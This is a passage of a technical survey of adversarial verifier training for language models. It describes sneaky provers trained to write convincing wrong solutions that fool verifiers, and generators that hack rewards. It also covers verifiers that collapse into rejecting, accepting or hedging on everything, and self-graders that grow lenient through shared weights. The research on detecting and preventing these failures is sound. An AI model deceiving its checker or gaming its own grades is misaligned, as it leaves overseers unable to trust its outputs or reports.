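The results depended on the exact reward. One version, which matches the theory, put correctness first. A solution that didn't fit the prover's role got a fixed penalty, and any other solution got the verifier's score. With this reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder for the sneaky prover to fool. A second version put persuasion first. A solution that scored below its batch average got −1, whether or not it was correct. A solution that scored above the average got its score as a reward if it fitted the role, and as a penalty if it didn't. With this reward, the sneaky prover needed more steps in each successive round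 to find convincing mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the correctness-first reward let the two roles drift into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky style and learn little about mathematics. This stall would not show up in the verifier's training accuracy. The team trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. It kept succeeding under the correctness-first reward, but under the persuasion-first reward it fell to near chance by the last round.

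### What people could check

The game was meant to make solutions legible, meaning easy for people to check. In the main test, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. A prover trained only for correct answers wrote longer and longer solutions that eventually became hard to understand. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimised ones.

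Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the initial model's, although the prover now solved far more problems. They became worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes. This result is weaker because it comes from a pilot in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

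### How large the verifier should be, and when to stop

The game ran similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote weak, repetitive solutions. Kirchner and colleagues think a model that small may be unable to check the work. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. They suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for only one verifier size, so poor settings may also explain both failures.

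In the main experiment, OpenAI ended each round's prover training when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Training longer risked lowering the helpful prover's accuracy, which declined toward the end of each round, possibly because the two roles share weights. OpenAI says the whole game ended once the sneaky prover could no longer produce convincing mistakes. Another round would then have given the verifier nothing new to learn from.

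But a failed search for exploits proves little about soundness unless the search was thorough, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that had no helpful role. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack of up to 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute still failed against two of the three kinds of attack until the final round.

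### The cost in accuracy

Training with the game raised accuracy only about half as much as training only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. They think they may have overestimated it, because the prover had to work out the answer and justify it in the same piece of text. They suggest having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution.

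*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) did this with much smaller models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver for correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work. In its faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it was given the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier learned from the translator's output in both roles.

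On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the faithful translations of its work scored 56.9%. In the ordinary game, where one model both solves and persuades, accuracy rose from 9.6% before training to only 22.3%. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so freezing the solver practically guaranteed the translations' accuracy.

It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people and showed only two rounds. In the second, the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier, which is at least a change in the right direction. Their comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

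### What a single message cannot prove

In the games so far, the verifier reads one message and decides without asking questions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that this restricts the verifier to problems in NP, the class in which every yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check. A verifier that can exchange several messages with the prover can in theory handle all of PSPACE, which is widely believed to be far larger.

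One of their experiments shows why questions help. The verifier must decide whether two graphs are the same apart from their node labels. It can pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. Verifiers that could ask questions learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, while those that received a single message did not improve.

The guarantee for a leading verifier also depends on restrictions. Anil and colleagues proved it for provers that always send the same message for the same input, and for verifiers that mix a set of fixed rules. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that without these restrictions, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, and vice versa. Their own game uses worst-case error instead of average error, because a verifier that can be fooled on one input in a million has a tiny average loss but isn't sound.

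Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times per prover update in the small token game. Hammond and Adam-Day's theory suggests that the prover should instead learn faster than the verifier to approach an equilibrium that the verifier leads. It also adds a term to the verifier's update that accounts for how the prover will respond. Calculating the exact term requires too much computation for large models, and Hammond and Adam-Day did not use it in their experiments.

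In a later test of several protocols on code, GPT-4o, as the prover, discussed a program with GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, which had to decide whether the program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. After eight rounds of training, every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The best two, which both used several exchanges, did better by around 11%.

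When the verifier trained alone, and when it judged a debate between two provers, it drifted toward rejecting nearly everything. Each round's training data included only the conversations in which the verifier had judged correctly. A verifier that rejects most programs misjudges most of the working ones, so most of the remaining examples were rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label in some conversations, and did so less often as training went on. This largely stopped the drift and improved every protocol's worst-case performance.

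### What keeps newer contests honest

The verifiers in these games learn from labels that the prover cannot alter. Newer adversarial designs bring in ground truth at other points, and this affects which mistakes they can correct.

In *RLAC* (2025), the verifier is a critic that identifies one specific possible error, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that crashes a program. An external validator then checks whether the error is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. An answer meets all its requirements only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a good critic makes it unnecessary to check the rest.

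For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, *RLAC* compared this with a method that checks every claim:

| Method | Factual precision | Incorrect facts per biography | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.653 | 11.97 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 0.723 | 8.92 | – |
| Checking every claim | 0.867 | 3.84 | 438,949 |
| Trained critic with validator | 0.889 | 3.03 | 76,800 |

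The method also beat earlier ones on code, with 9% of their training data. The validator ensures that the critic gains nothing from false accusations, but it doesn't check for errors the critic misses. The generator therefore earns full reward for flawed answers that contain only those errors. If the critic stopped improving, the generator could keep making any mistakes the critic can't find. Like a discriminator's accuracy, the critic's success rate falls both when the generator improves and when it only learns to evade the critic.

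Other designs train a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as or instead of its final answer. Human labels for each step are expensive, so an adversarial version learns to score by training against the generator. The token-level reward that Fanconi and colleagues learned from expert solutions is one example, and it failed badly on one of their models. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the verifier judges slices of reasoning, each around 320 tokens long, as sound or unsound. The generator's reward is the share of slices judged sound, plus 1 if the final answer matches the answer key.

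The verifier earns one reward for telling the generator's slices from slices of reference solutions, and another when its verdicts agree with the correctness of the final answer. Neither reward directly measures whether a step is valid, because a correct answer can follow a bad step and style alone may reveal who wrote a slice. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the verifier to distinguish Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's. The generator's writing came to resemble Gemini's so closely that experts could tell the two apart only 55.9% of the time, down from 82.3%. The contest can evidently teach style, and in the main method the reward is tied to correctness mostly through the answer key.

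A 7-billion-parameter generator scored 54.0% on AIME24, a maths competition set, before this training. Reinforcement learning with the answer key alone raised the score to 56.3%, adding a fixed version of the verifier raised it to 58.6%, and co-training raised it to 61.3%. The 2.7-point gain from co-training over the fixed verifier is less than one problem out of 30, but the results are averages of three training runs, and AIME25 showed a similar gain of 2.3 points. The generator's entropy hardly changed.

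Liu and colleagues also tried removing the answer key from the generator's reward. They stopped each solution after three slices and used only the verifier's scores as the reward. This variant reached 57.7% in 6 hours, compared with 56.3% in 16 hours for ordinary training with the key. It is also the variant most exposed to reward hacking, so a much longer run would be informative.

The main co-training run lasted 400 steps. The biography runs in *RLAC* amount to between 8 and 16 passes over the 120 training topics, at 4,800 validator calls per pass (ten biographies per topic and four accusations per biography). Neither paper reports a stall. Some of the collapses described earlier took only 120 to 400 steps, so the newer designs have avoided the fastest kinds of collapse, but their runs are too short to rule out slower ones. The clearest stalls in this line of work appeared in the older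 games, when Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier and when Hammond and Adam-Day kept only correct verdicts for eight rounds.

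## Verifiers that give every solution the same verdict

The verifiers in Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment drifted toward rejecting nearly everything because most of their training examples were rejections. Other verifiers end up accepting everything or scoring everything near the middle of the scale. In each case, the verifier can get a decent reward without reading the solution. The generator learns nothing because its advantages are all zero when every solution gets the same verdict.

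Accuracy is a poor way to spot these failures. Dash and colleagues use a better measure in their analysis of noisy verifiers. Suppose a verifier accepts a share *a* of right solutions and rejects a share *r* of wrong ones. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, its average verdict is

$$(1-r)+(a+r-1)\,S$$

where *S* is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. The factor *a* + *r* − 1 is the gap between how often the verifier accepts right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones. A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. A verifier that always accepts, always rejects or flips a coin has a gap of 0.

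A generator can learn a lot from a verifier with a small gap, as long as the gap isn't zero. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a gap of 0.59 when it judged one checklist item at a time and only 0.14 when it judged whole responses. Dash and colleagues trained a generator on each kind of verdict. The generator's IFEval score rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with the checklist verdicts and to 80.8% with the whole-response verdicts. The 0.14 probably understates the verifier's accuracy, because the verifier may also have rejected responses for faults that IFEval's rules don't cover.

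### Rejecting everything

*RL Tango* trains a generator and a separate verifier on maths problems with known answers. After a warm-up of 40 steps for the verifier alone, the loop runs as follows:

1. The generator writes five solutions to each problem, divided into marked steps. The verifier judges every step and then the solution as a whole.
2. The generator's update mixes two advantages, one from the answer key and one from the verifier's verdicts on the steps.
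3. After three such updates, the verifier gets one. It judges the same solution several times, and each judgement earns a reward if its final verdict agrees with the answer key.

In symbols, the generator's advantage and the verifier's reward are

$$A_g=(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{key}}+\alpha\,A_{\text{steps}},\qquad r_v=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the final verdict matches the key}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

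With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, which limits reward hacking late in training. The verifier gets no labels for individual steps, so it has to identify which steps are wrong to get the final verdict right.

Early in training, the verifier can earn the reward more easily by rejecting every solution than by learning to tell right ones from wrong ones, because most solutions are wrong. The generator averaged only 25.8% on five maths benchmarks before reinforcement learning began. If a batch contains 10 right solutions and 90 wrong ones, a verifier that rejects all of them agrees with the answer key 90% of the time.

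*RL Tango* counters this by giving each solution a weight proportional to one over the square root of the size of its class. The 10 right solutions get a weight of 1/√10, or 0.316, and the 90 wrong ones get 1/√90, or 0.105. The totals are 3.16 and 9.49, so the balance between right and wrong moves from 1:9 to 1:3. To see why this matters, compare constant rejection with a beginner's verifier that judges 80% of each kind correctly:

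| Weight of each solution | Right : wrong | Constant rejection scores | Beginner's verifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 : 9 | 90% | 80% |
| One over the square root of class size | 1 : 3 | 75% | 80% |
| One over class size | 1 : 1 | 50% | 80% |

With equal weights, a verifier that has learned something useful can score lower than one that rejects every solution. If it accepts 80% of right solutions, it scores higher only if it accepts fewer than 9% of wrong ones. Square-root weights raise that limit to 27%.

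Balancing the two classes fully would raise it further, but each of the 10 right solutions would then count nine times as much as a wrong one, and a few odd examples could dominate the update. The square root looks like a compromise between the two problems.

With GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantage instead of the reward. All the judgements in a group concern the same solution, so they belong to the same class and get the same weight. Multiplying their rewards by that weight would also multiply the standard deviation by it, so the weight would cancel when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

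Reweighting also has to take effect early. Suppose the verifier now accepts a correct solution only 1% of the time. All five of its judgements will then be rejections 95% of the time (0.99⁵). Those groups have no spread, so they can't correct the verifier however heavily they are weighted.

The weights can't be fixed in advance either, because the balance of correct and incorrect solutions shifts as the generator improves. Once 90% of solutions are correct, a verifier can be right 90% of the time by accepting everything. *RL Tango* therefore tracks the number of solutions in each class with a running average that gives the old value a weight of 0.8 at each verifier update. Old counts lose half their influence after about three verifier updates, or nine generator updates.

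The whole system did well. The generator and verifier each had 7 billion parameters, and training ran for 200 generator steps:

| | Maths average | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Other reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.8% | 66.6% | 3.3% | 52.8% |
| GRPO with the answer key only | 37.0% | 74.6% | 10.0% | 57.6% |
| GRPO with the trained verifier | 46.1% | 81.4% | 20.0% | 61.1% |

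The doubling on AIME 2025 amounts to three extra problems out of 30. But the generator also gained nearly seven points on MATH500, which has 500 problems, and the overall gains were about as large with two other reinforcement learning algorithms.

The verifier improved too. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, it scored 43.9, close to the 45.5 of a maths model ten times its size. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a verifier that rejects everything scores zero. Tracking a similar score during training would also make it possible to detect a verifier that rejects every solution.

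These results don't show how much the reweighting contributed. *RL Tango*'s ablations froze one model at a time instead of testing the reweighting separately, and used the simple task of joining the last letters of a list of words. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for 20 steps and ended up worse than when it was trained with the answer key alone. With the generator frozen, the verifier soon plateaued. Updating both worked best, but every run with an updated verifier presumably used the reweighting.

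*LaSeR* (2025) provides better evidence on weighting. In its method, one model solves a problem and then scores its own solution using the probability it gives to one chosen token. The paper compared results with and without class weights and found that the weights reduced the bias toward the larger class, while reasoning accuracy stayed high.

Another option is to balance the right and wrong solutions in the verifier's training data. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier that writes a critique before its verdict began to hack its reward when about 75% of its training solutions were wrong. Sampling equal numbers of each solved the problem, and the verifier's reward then rose gradually with its F1 score. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) balances its training data for the same reason. In *CoVerRL*, balanced sampling prevented constant rejection even without an answer key.

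A share of 75% wrong is the same 1:3 balance that square-root weights produced in the example above. Those weights may therefore be too weak when right solutions are that rare, although the two verifiers differ in many other ways. Equal sampling, however, has to either discard 80 of the wrong solutions from a batch of 10 right and 90 wrong, or repeat the 10 right ones many times.

### Scoring everything in the middle

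A verifier that gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts can avoid clearly marking any solution as right or wrong. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *V1* when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to judge them. In their training method, V1-PairRL, the model writes four programs for each problem and then scores them in pairs. Each program is run on test cases to determine whether it is correct. The generator's reward depends only on the test results, while the verifier's reward depends on how close its scores are to those results.

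Let the verifier's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, be *v*, and let *y* be 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An obvious reward is 1 − |*v* − *y*|. Singh and colleagues say that with this reward, the verifier learns to give every program a score of about 0.5. That score is never badly wrong, but it is useless for telling correct programs from wrong ones.

This is a little surprising, because hedging doesn't maximise the reward. A score of 0.5 always earns exactly 0.5. A verifier that always answers 0 or 1 earns its accuracy, which is better as soon as it is right more than half the time. In general, if the verifier thinks a program is right with probability *c*, the expected reward for a score *v* is

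$$c\,v+(1-c)(1-v)$$

This is linear in *v*, so the best score is always at one end of the range unless *c* is exactly ½. Hedging therefore only makes sense for a verifier whose guesses are no better than chance. But a verifier may be that weak early in training, and always answering 0.5 may be easier to learn than a judgement that is right slightly more than half the time.

Singh and colleagues' fix is to pay nothing for a score that is more than 0.2 from the truth. For a pair of programs A and B, the reward becomes

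$$r=\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\,\big]\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

Suppose program A is right and the verifier gives it 0.9, while program B is wrong and gets 0.3. The old reward is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2, or 0.80. Under the new rule, B's score is too far from 0 to count, so the reward is 0.9 / 2, or 0.45. A verifier that gives both programs 0.5 now earns nothing, while even one that guesses 0 or 1 at random earns 0.5 on average.

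The threshold gives the verifier no reward for partial progress, such as raising the score of a correct program from 0.5 to 0.7. The verifier has to output a score of at least 0.8 to earn any reward, and one that has already settled firmly on 0.5 will hardly ever do that. So the threshold is probably better at preventing a verifier from giving every solution the same score than at correcting one that already does.

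It also doesn't reward the verifier for reporting its uncertainty accurately. A reward based on squared error, 1 − (*v* − *y*)², would, because the expected reward is highest when *v* = *c*. However, an unskilled verifier would then maximize its reward by answering 0.5 for every solution, which brings back the original problem at the start of training.

### Solutions that are too easy to judge

If Singh and colleagues trained the verifier on pairs of wrong programs, the generator could also collapse into writing empty or obviously wrong ones. The verifier would then earn nearly full reward by scoring them near 0, so its accuracy would look excellent even though the generator could no longer write working programs.

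It is less obvious why the generator would produce empty programs, since they fail the tests and earn nothing. The cause is probably that the two models share weights, so an update that raises the verifier's reward also changes the generator and may make it worse. Once all four programs in a group are empty, they all fail and earn the same reward, so the tests no longer push the generator back toward working code.

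Singh and colleagues address this by training the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. If all four of the model's attempts at a problem fail, the verifier isn't trained on that problem, so the model can't make the verifier's job easier by writing only bad programs.

The same rule discourages constant rejection, because at least half of the programs in the verifier's training data are now correct. But it also raises the score for constant acceptance. If pairs are random and the generator solves a problem with probability *s*, both programs are correct in *s* / (2 − *s*) of the permitted pairs. Accepting everything scores 1 on those pairs and 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.67 at *s* = 0.5 and 0.83 at *s* = 0.8. As the generator improves, the verifier therefore gains less from reading the programs. Weighting correct and incorrect programs differently would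 offset this.

V1-PairRL did beat its alternatives. Singh and colleagues first had each model write 16 programs per problem and choose one itself. On LiveCodeBench-v5, a set of programming problems, the model trained on pairs reached 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for one trained to score programs individually. It also led by about seven points on two other benchmarks.

The training also improved the programs. Without any selection, the model beat one trained only to write programs by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on the three benchmarks. This comparison is fairly strict because both models had eight samples per problem during training, and the paired model used four of its eight for judging. It learned to program better from half as many programs.

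Singh and colleagues also found that training the verifier on the model's current programs gave better results on every benchmark than training it on programs collected before the run. But they report no run that removes only the threshold or only the pairing rule. The evidence for those two fixes is therefore the account of what went wrong without them, plus a 150-step run that worked with both.

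### Accepting everything

Even without any training, language models tend to score solutions too high when they judge them one at a time. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, only 4 of 16 programs were correct, but the model gave 12 of the 16 the top score of 10. It then chose a program that was too slow to pass, but chose a correct one when it compared programs in pairs. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, pairwise judging raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 66.1% to 73.3%.

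Training can make this generosity much worse if the verifier's verdicts are also the generator's reward and the two roles share weights. Both conditions held in Dash and colleagues' experiments with Soft-SVeRL, where a 7-billion-parameter model judged its own responses against a checklist, usually of five to eight items, and earned a reward based on the share of items it judged satisfied.

Dash and colleagues give two reasons why such a model drifts toward always answering yes. The first is correlated priors, meaning that a model may overrate the responses it writes most easily. Testing the verifier on other models' responses could miss this, because the errors that matter are in the model's own current output.

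The second is gradient coupling, their name for the way shared weights let an update raise the reward through softer grading. Write π for the model as generator and *R* for its own grade, both with weights θ. By the product rule, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

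The first part makes well-graded responses more likely. The second part raises the grades of responses the model already writes, and it is zero when the verifier is separate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning code treats the reward as a fixed number and never computes the second part. The verifier can still become more lenient if its answers are trained on the reward they produce, or because the two roles share weights, so training the generator also changes how the verifier grades. In their unprotected run, Dash and colleagues trained both roles on the verifier's own reward.

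The IFEval score in that run fell to 55.1% by step 400, even though the measured reward improved. The score stayed flat when the verifier was a frozen copy of the initial model, so the initial model's poor judgement alone can't explain the fall. Most of the damage seems to have come from letting the grades change along with the responses.

A verifier that accepted everything would only stop the generator from learning. For performance to fall this far, the model must have learned something harmful. Perhaps the grades still differed between responses, but for the wrong reasons. The runs also had no KL penalty to limit the drift.

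Soft-SVeRL adds two terms to the objective to prevent this:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}-\lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

- The first term trains the generator. The model votes several times on each checklist item, and an item passes if at least 75% of the votes are yes. A response gets full reward if every item passes, and otherwise a scaled-down reward for the share that do.
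- The second term trains the verifier to match labels. Some are gold examples, whose labels are known and which act as an anchor. Others are replayed examples from the current run, which the model labels itself. An item with at least 75% yes votes counts as satisfied and one with at most 37.5% as failed. The model ignores the cases in between.
- The third term is a penalty on yes votes in responses that failed at least one item.

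Suppose a response has five checklist items with eight votes on each, and the items get 8, 8, 7, 5 and 1 yes votes. Six yes votes are enough to pass, so three items pass and the response earns partial credit. Those three become replayed examples of satisfied items. The item with one yes vote becomes an example of a failed item, and the model discards the item with five. Because the response failed overall, the penalty lowers the chance of a yes on every item, including the three that the model may have judged correctly. Giving the penalty too much weight would therefore make the verifier too harsh.

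The penalty comes from a calculation about what a verifier would need to do to make good responses more likely. Dash and colleagues assume that the generator is already the best possible one for the current grades, subject to a KL penalty of strength τ. The gradient for the verifier is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\nabla R\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[\nabla R\big]\Big)$$

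where the first average is over good responses and the second over the generator's own. Raising every grade by the same amount changes both averages equally, so the verifier gains nothing from being more lenient across the board. The penalty is a rough version of the second average. It uses only responses that failed, because penalising everything would also punish the model for recognising its successes.

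The penalty can slow a drift toward leniency, but it can't reverse a complete collapse. If the verifier ever accepted every item, no response would count as failed, so the penalty would never apply. The replayed examples would all be labeled "satisfied", since their labels come from the same votes. Only the gold examples could then correct the verifier.

Training a verifier on labels can also harm the generator when the two share weights. *LaSeR* compared two ways of teaching a model to score its own solutions. Ordinary supervised training pushed the probability of the scoring token from nearly 0 toward 1 for correct solutions, which markedly lowered the model's rewards for solving problems. *LaSeR*'s own loss moves that probability only toward a fixed multiple of the probability a reference model gives the token, a much smaller change that interfered far less with problem solving.

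Dash and colleagues tested four versions of the full recipe, each for 100 steps:

| Version | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Gold examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Replayed examples added | 76.27% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.02% |

Each change helped by less than a point. With IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error of a single score is nearly two points, though comparing two models on the same prompts reduces the error. The total gain of 3.1 points is therefore more convincing than the order of the individual changes. By comparison, the frozen copy of the initial model produced no gain in twice as many steps.

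However, all four versions had gold examples and some penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two prevents collapse, or whether either alone would be enough. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that fell to 55.1%, so a slower drift toward leniency could easily have gone unnoticed.

Separate verifiers did much better. With GPT-OSS-20B as a fixed judge, the same starting model reached 84.2% after 500 steps, and with the larger GPT-OSS-120B it reached 85.0%. Part of that lead may come from the longer training, but most of it was already there after 200 steps. Rewards from IFEval-style rules, with no learned judge, led to 88.9%. Self-verification avoids running a second model, but so far it has needed labelled examples and produced a much smaller improvement.

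## Rewarding agreement when there is no answer key

Majority-vote training needs no labelled examples. It treats the model's most common answer to a problem as correct and rewards every solution that reaches that answer. Some self-play systems label their proposer's problems the same way.

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. A GRPO update then uses 32 of these solutions, with a reward of 1 for those whose final answer matches the label and 0 for the rest.

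Rewarding agreement works surprisingly well. It raised the score of a maths model with 7 billion parameters from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than the original model's majority answers, so it had learned to do more than repeat those answers.

### How a wrong vote can give right rewards

On AIME 2024, the label was at first right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were the same as an answer key would have given. A wrong solution correctly gets 0 whenever its answer differs from the label, even if the label is wrong too, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The original model's mistakes were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

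Suppose all 32 solutions to a problem are wrong. The number of right rewards then depends on how many of them share the most popular answer:

| Solutions sharing the popular wrong answer | Right rewards | Advantage of the popular answer | Advantage of any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 of 32 | +1.48 | −0.67 |
| 20 | 12 of 32 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 30 | 2 of 32 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 32 | 0 of 32 | 0 | – |

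The advantages show that reward accuracy overstates how well the vote works. With an answer key, all 32 solutions would get 0 and the group would produce no update. But even the group with 22 correct rewards makes a wrong answer more likely when the vote sets the rewards. If one of the two minority solutions in the third row were correct, its advantage would still be −3.87. Once all 32 solutions agree, they all get the same reward, so the group's rewards can no longer change the answer.

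Taking more samples doesn't solve this. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote of 33 samples then gives the wrong label about 12% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%. If the model is right 40% of the time, the wrong label wins about 88% of the smaller votes and 98% of the larger ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error and point out that a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one. Telling them apart generally requires outside supervision.

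The method helps even on problems where the vote is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that this is because the rest of the batch matters far more than the problem's own label. All problems share the model's weights, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own samples account for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. If wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of problems. The useful signal, which has a common direction, grows in proportion to that number.

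In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. By a first-order estimate, the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also tested training with an answer key after flipping some of its rewards. Flipping up to 30% of them at random preserved the direction of the update. Flipping the same share by a single rule across all problems, which targeted the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses, ruined it. The damage therefore depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors follow a shared pattern. Training with the answer key still gave better final results than training with votes.

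### The consensus trap

Majority-vote training rewards agreement, so the model's answers lose the variety that made wrong majority votes fairly harmless. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap and measured it in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% during training, while label accuracy stayed near 70%.

Every reward is right when the label is right, which accounts for 70 percentage points of reward accuracy. The other 30% of problems therefore contributed about 25 points at the start and 10 at the end, so the share of wrong rewards on those problems rose from roughly 17% to 67%. The wrong rewards went to solutions with the popular wrong answer, or to right solutions that the vote had overruled.

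He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived the mechanism for a single problem. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and τ the strength of the KL penalty. If training fully optimised the current vote's reward, the new probability *p*′ would satisfy

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\tau}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A real update moves *p* only part of the way, but the next vote pushes it in the same direction. If the majority answer never changes and each update has some effect, *p* converges to 1. The formula doesn't include correctness, so training amplifies the model's first preference whether it is right or wrong.

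In experiments on about 17,000 maths problems, training with a vote as the reward at first matched training with an answer key. Later the measured reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The most stable settings tested only delayed the collapse to around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. In another experiment, a model was trained on 25 problems one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward instead of a vote. Training changed whether the model's top answer was right in only 3 cases and strengthened its original preference in the other 22.

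The outcome thus depends largely on whether the model starts out more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, which varies a lot between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80%, while a base Qwen model of the same size fell to nearly zero by step 200. A base Llama model failed by step 40.

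He and colleagues propose using this to test which models are worth training. They record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. Measuring reward accuracy seems to require ground-truth labels, since they define it by comparing each reward with the one an answer key would give. Their claim that the test needs no such labels therefore seems to hold only for the training it involves.

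### Why more problems can make collapse likelier

He et al. ran majority-vote training for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Training was stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. In another run, they chose 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on other benchmarks improved. They suspect that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was half as large with 32 problems as with 512.

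A theory of one problem at a time can't explain this. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, therefore modelled many yes-or-no problems together. Let *zᵢ* be the model's log-odds of answering yes to problem *i*, so that zero means undecided. Each *zᵢ* is the sum of a parameter *uᵢ* that affects only this problem and a shared parameter *v* that moves all answers the same way:

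$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

In a language model, *v* could stand for a preferred format or a favourite number. The coupling λ measures how strongly it affects each answer. With three samples per vote, the average push on a single problem is

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where *p* is the probability of yes. It points toward yes if *p* is above ½ and toward no if *p* is below ½. With *N* problems and learning rate η, each answer then changes at the rate

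$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

where the bar denotes the average over all problems.

1. The first term makes the model surer of its current answer to problem *i*. It shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem gets only a 1/*N* share of the training.
2. The second term comes from the shared parameter, which every problem trains, so *N* doesn't slow it down.
3. If half the problems lean toward yes and half toward no, the average push is zero and *v* stays put.
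4. Sampling noise soon moves *v* slightly, say toward yes. While *p* lies between 0.21 and 0.79, *F* increases with *z*. The yes problems then push harder and the no problems push back less, so the shift grows.
5. Outside that range the shift shrinks. The result depends on whether the problems become confident before the shared shift is large enough to flip the minority.

With more problems, each takes longer to become confident, which leaves the shared shift more time to grow. If *a* is the initial size of the log-odds, δ the size of the first random shift and *F*\* the maximum of *F*, collapse begins at about

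$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

problems. For λ = 0.1 and a model that is 62% sure of each answer, the second logarithm is 0.514. Ding estimated the numerator from simulations at 2.64, which gives a threshold of 514 problems. The simulated threshold for that case was 536.

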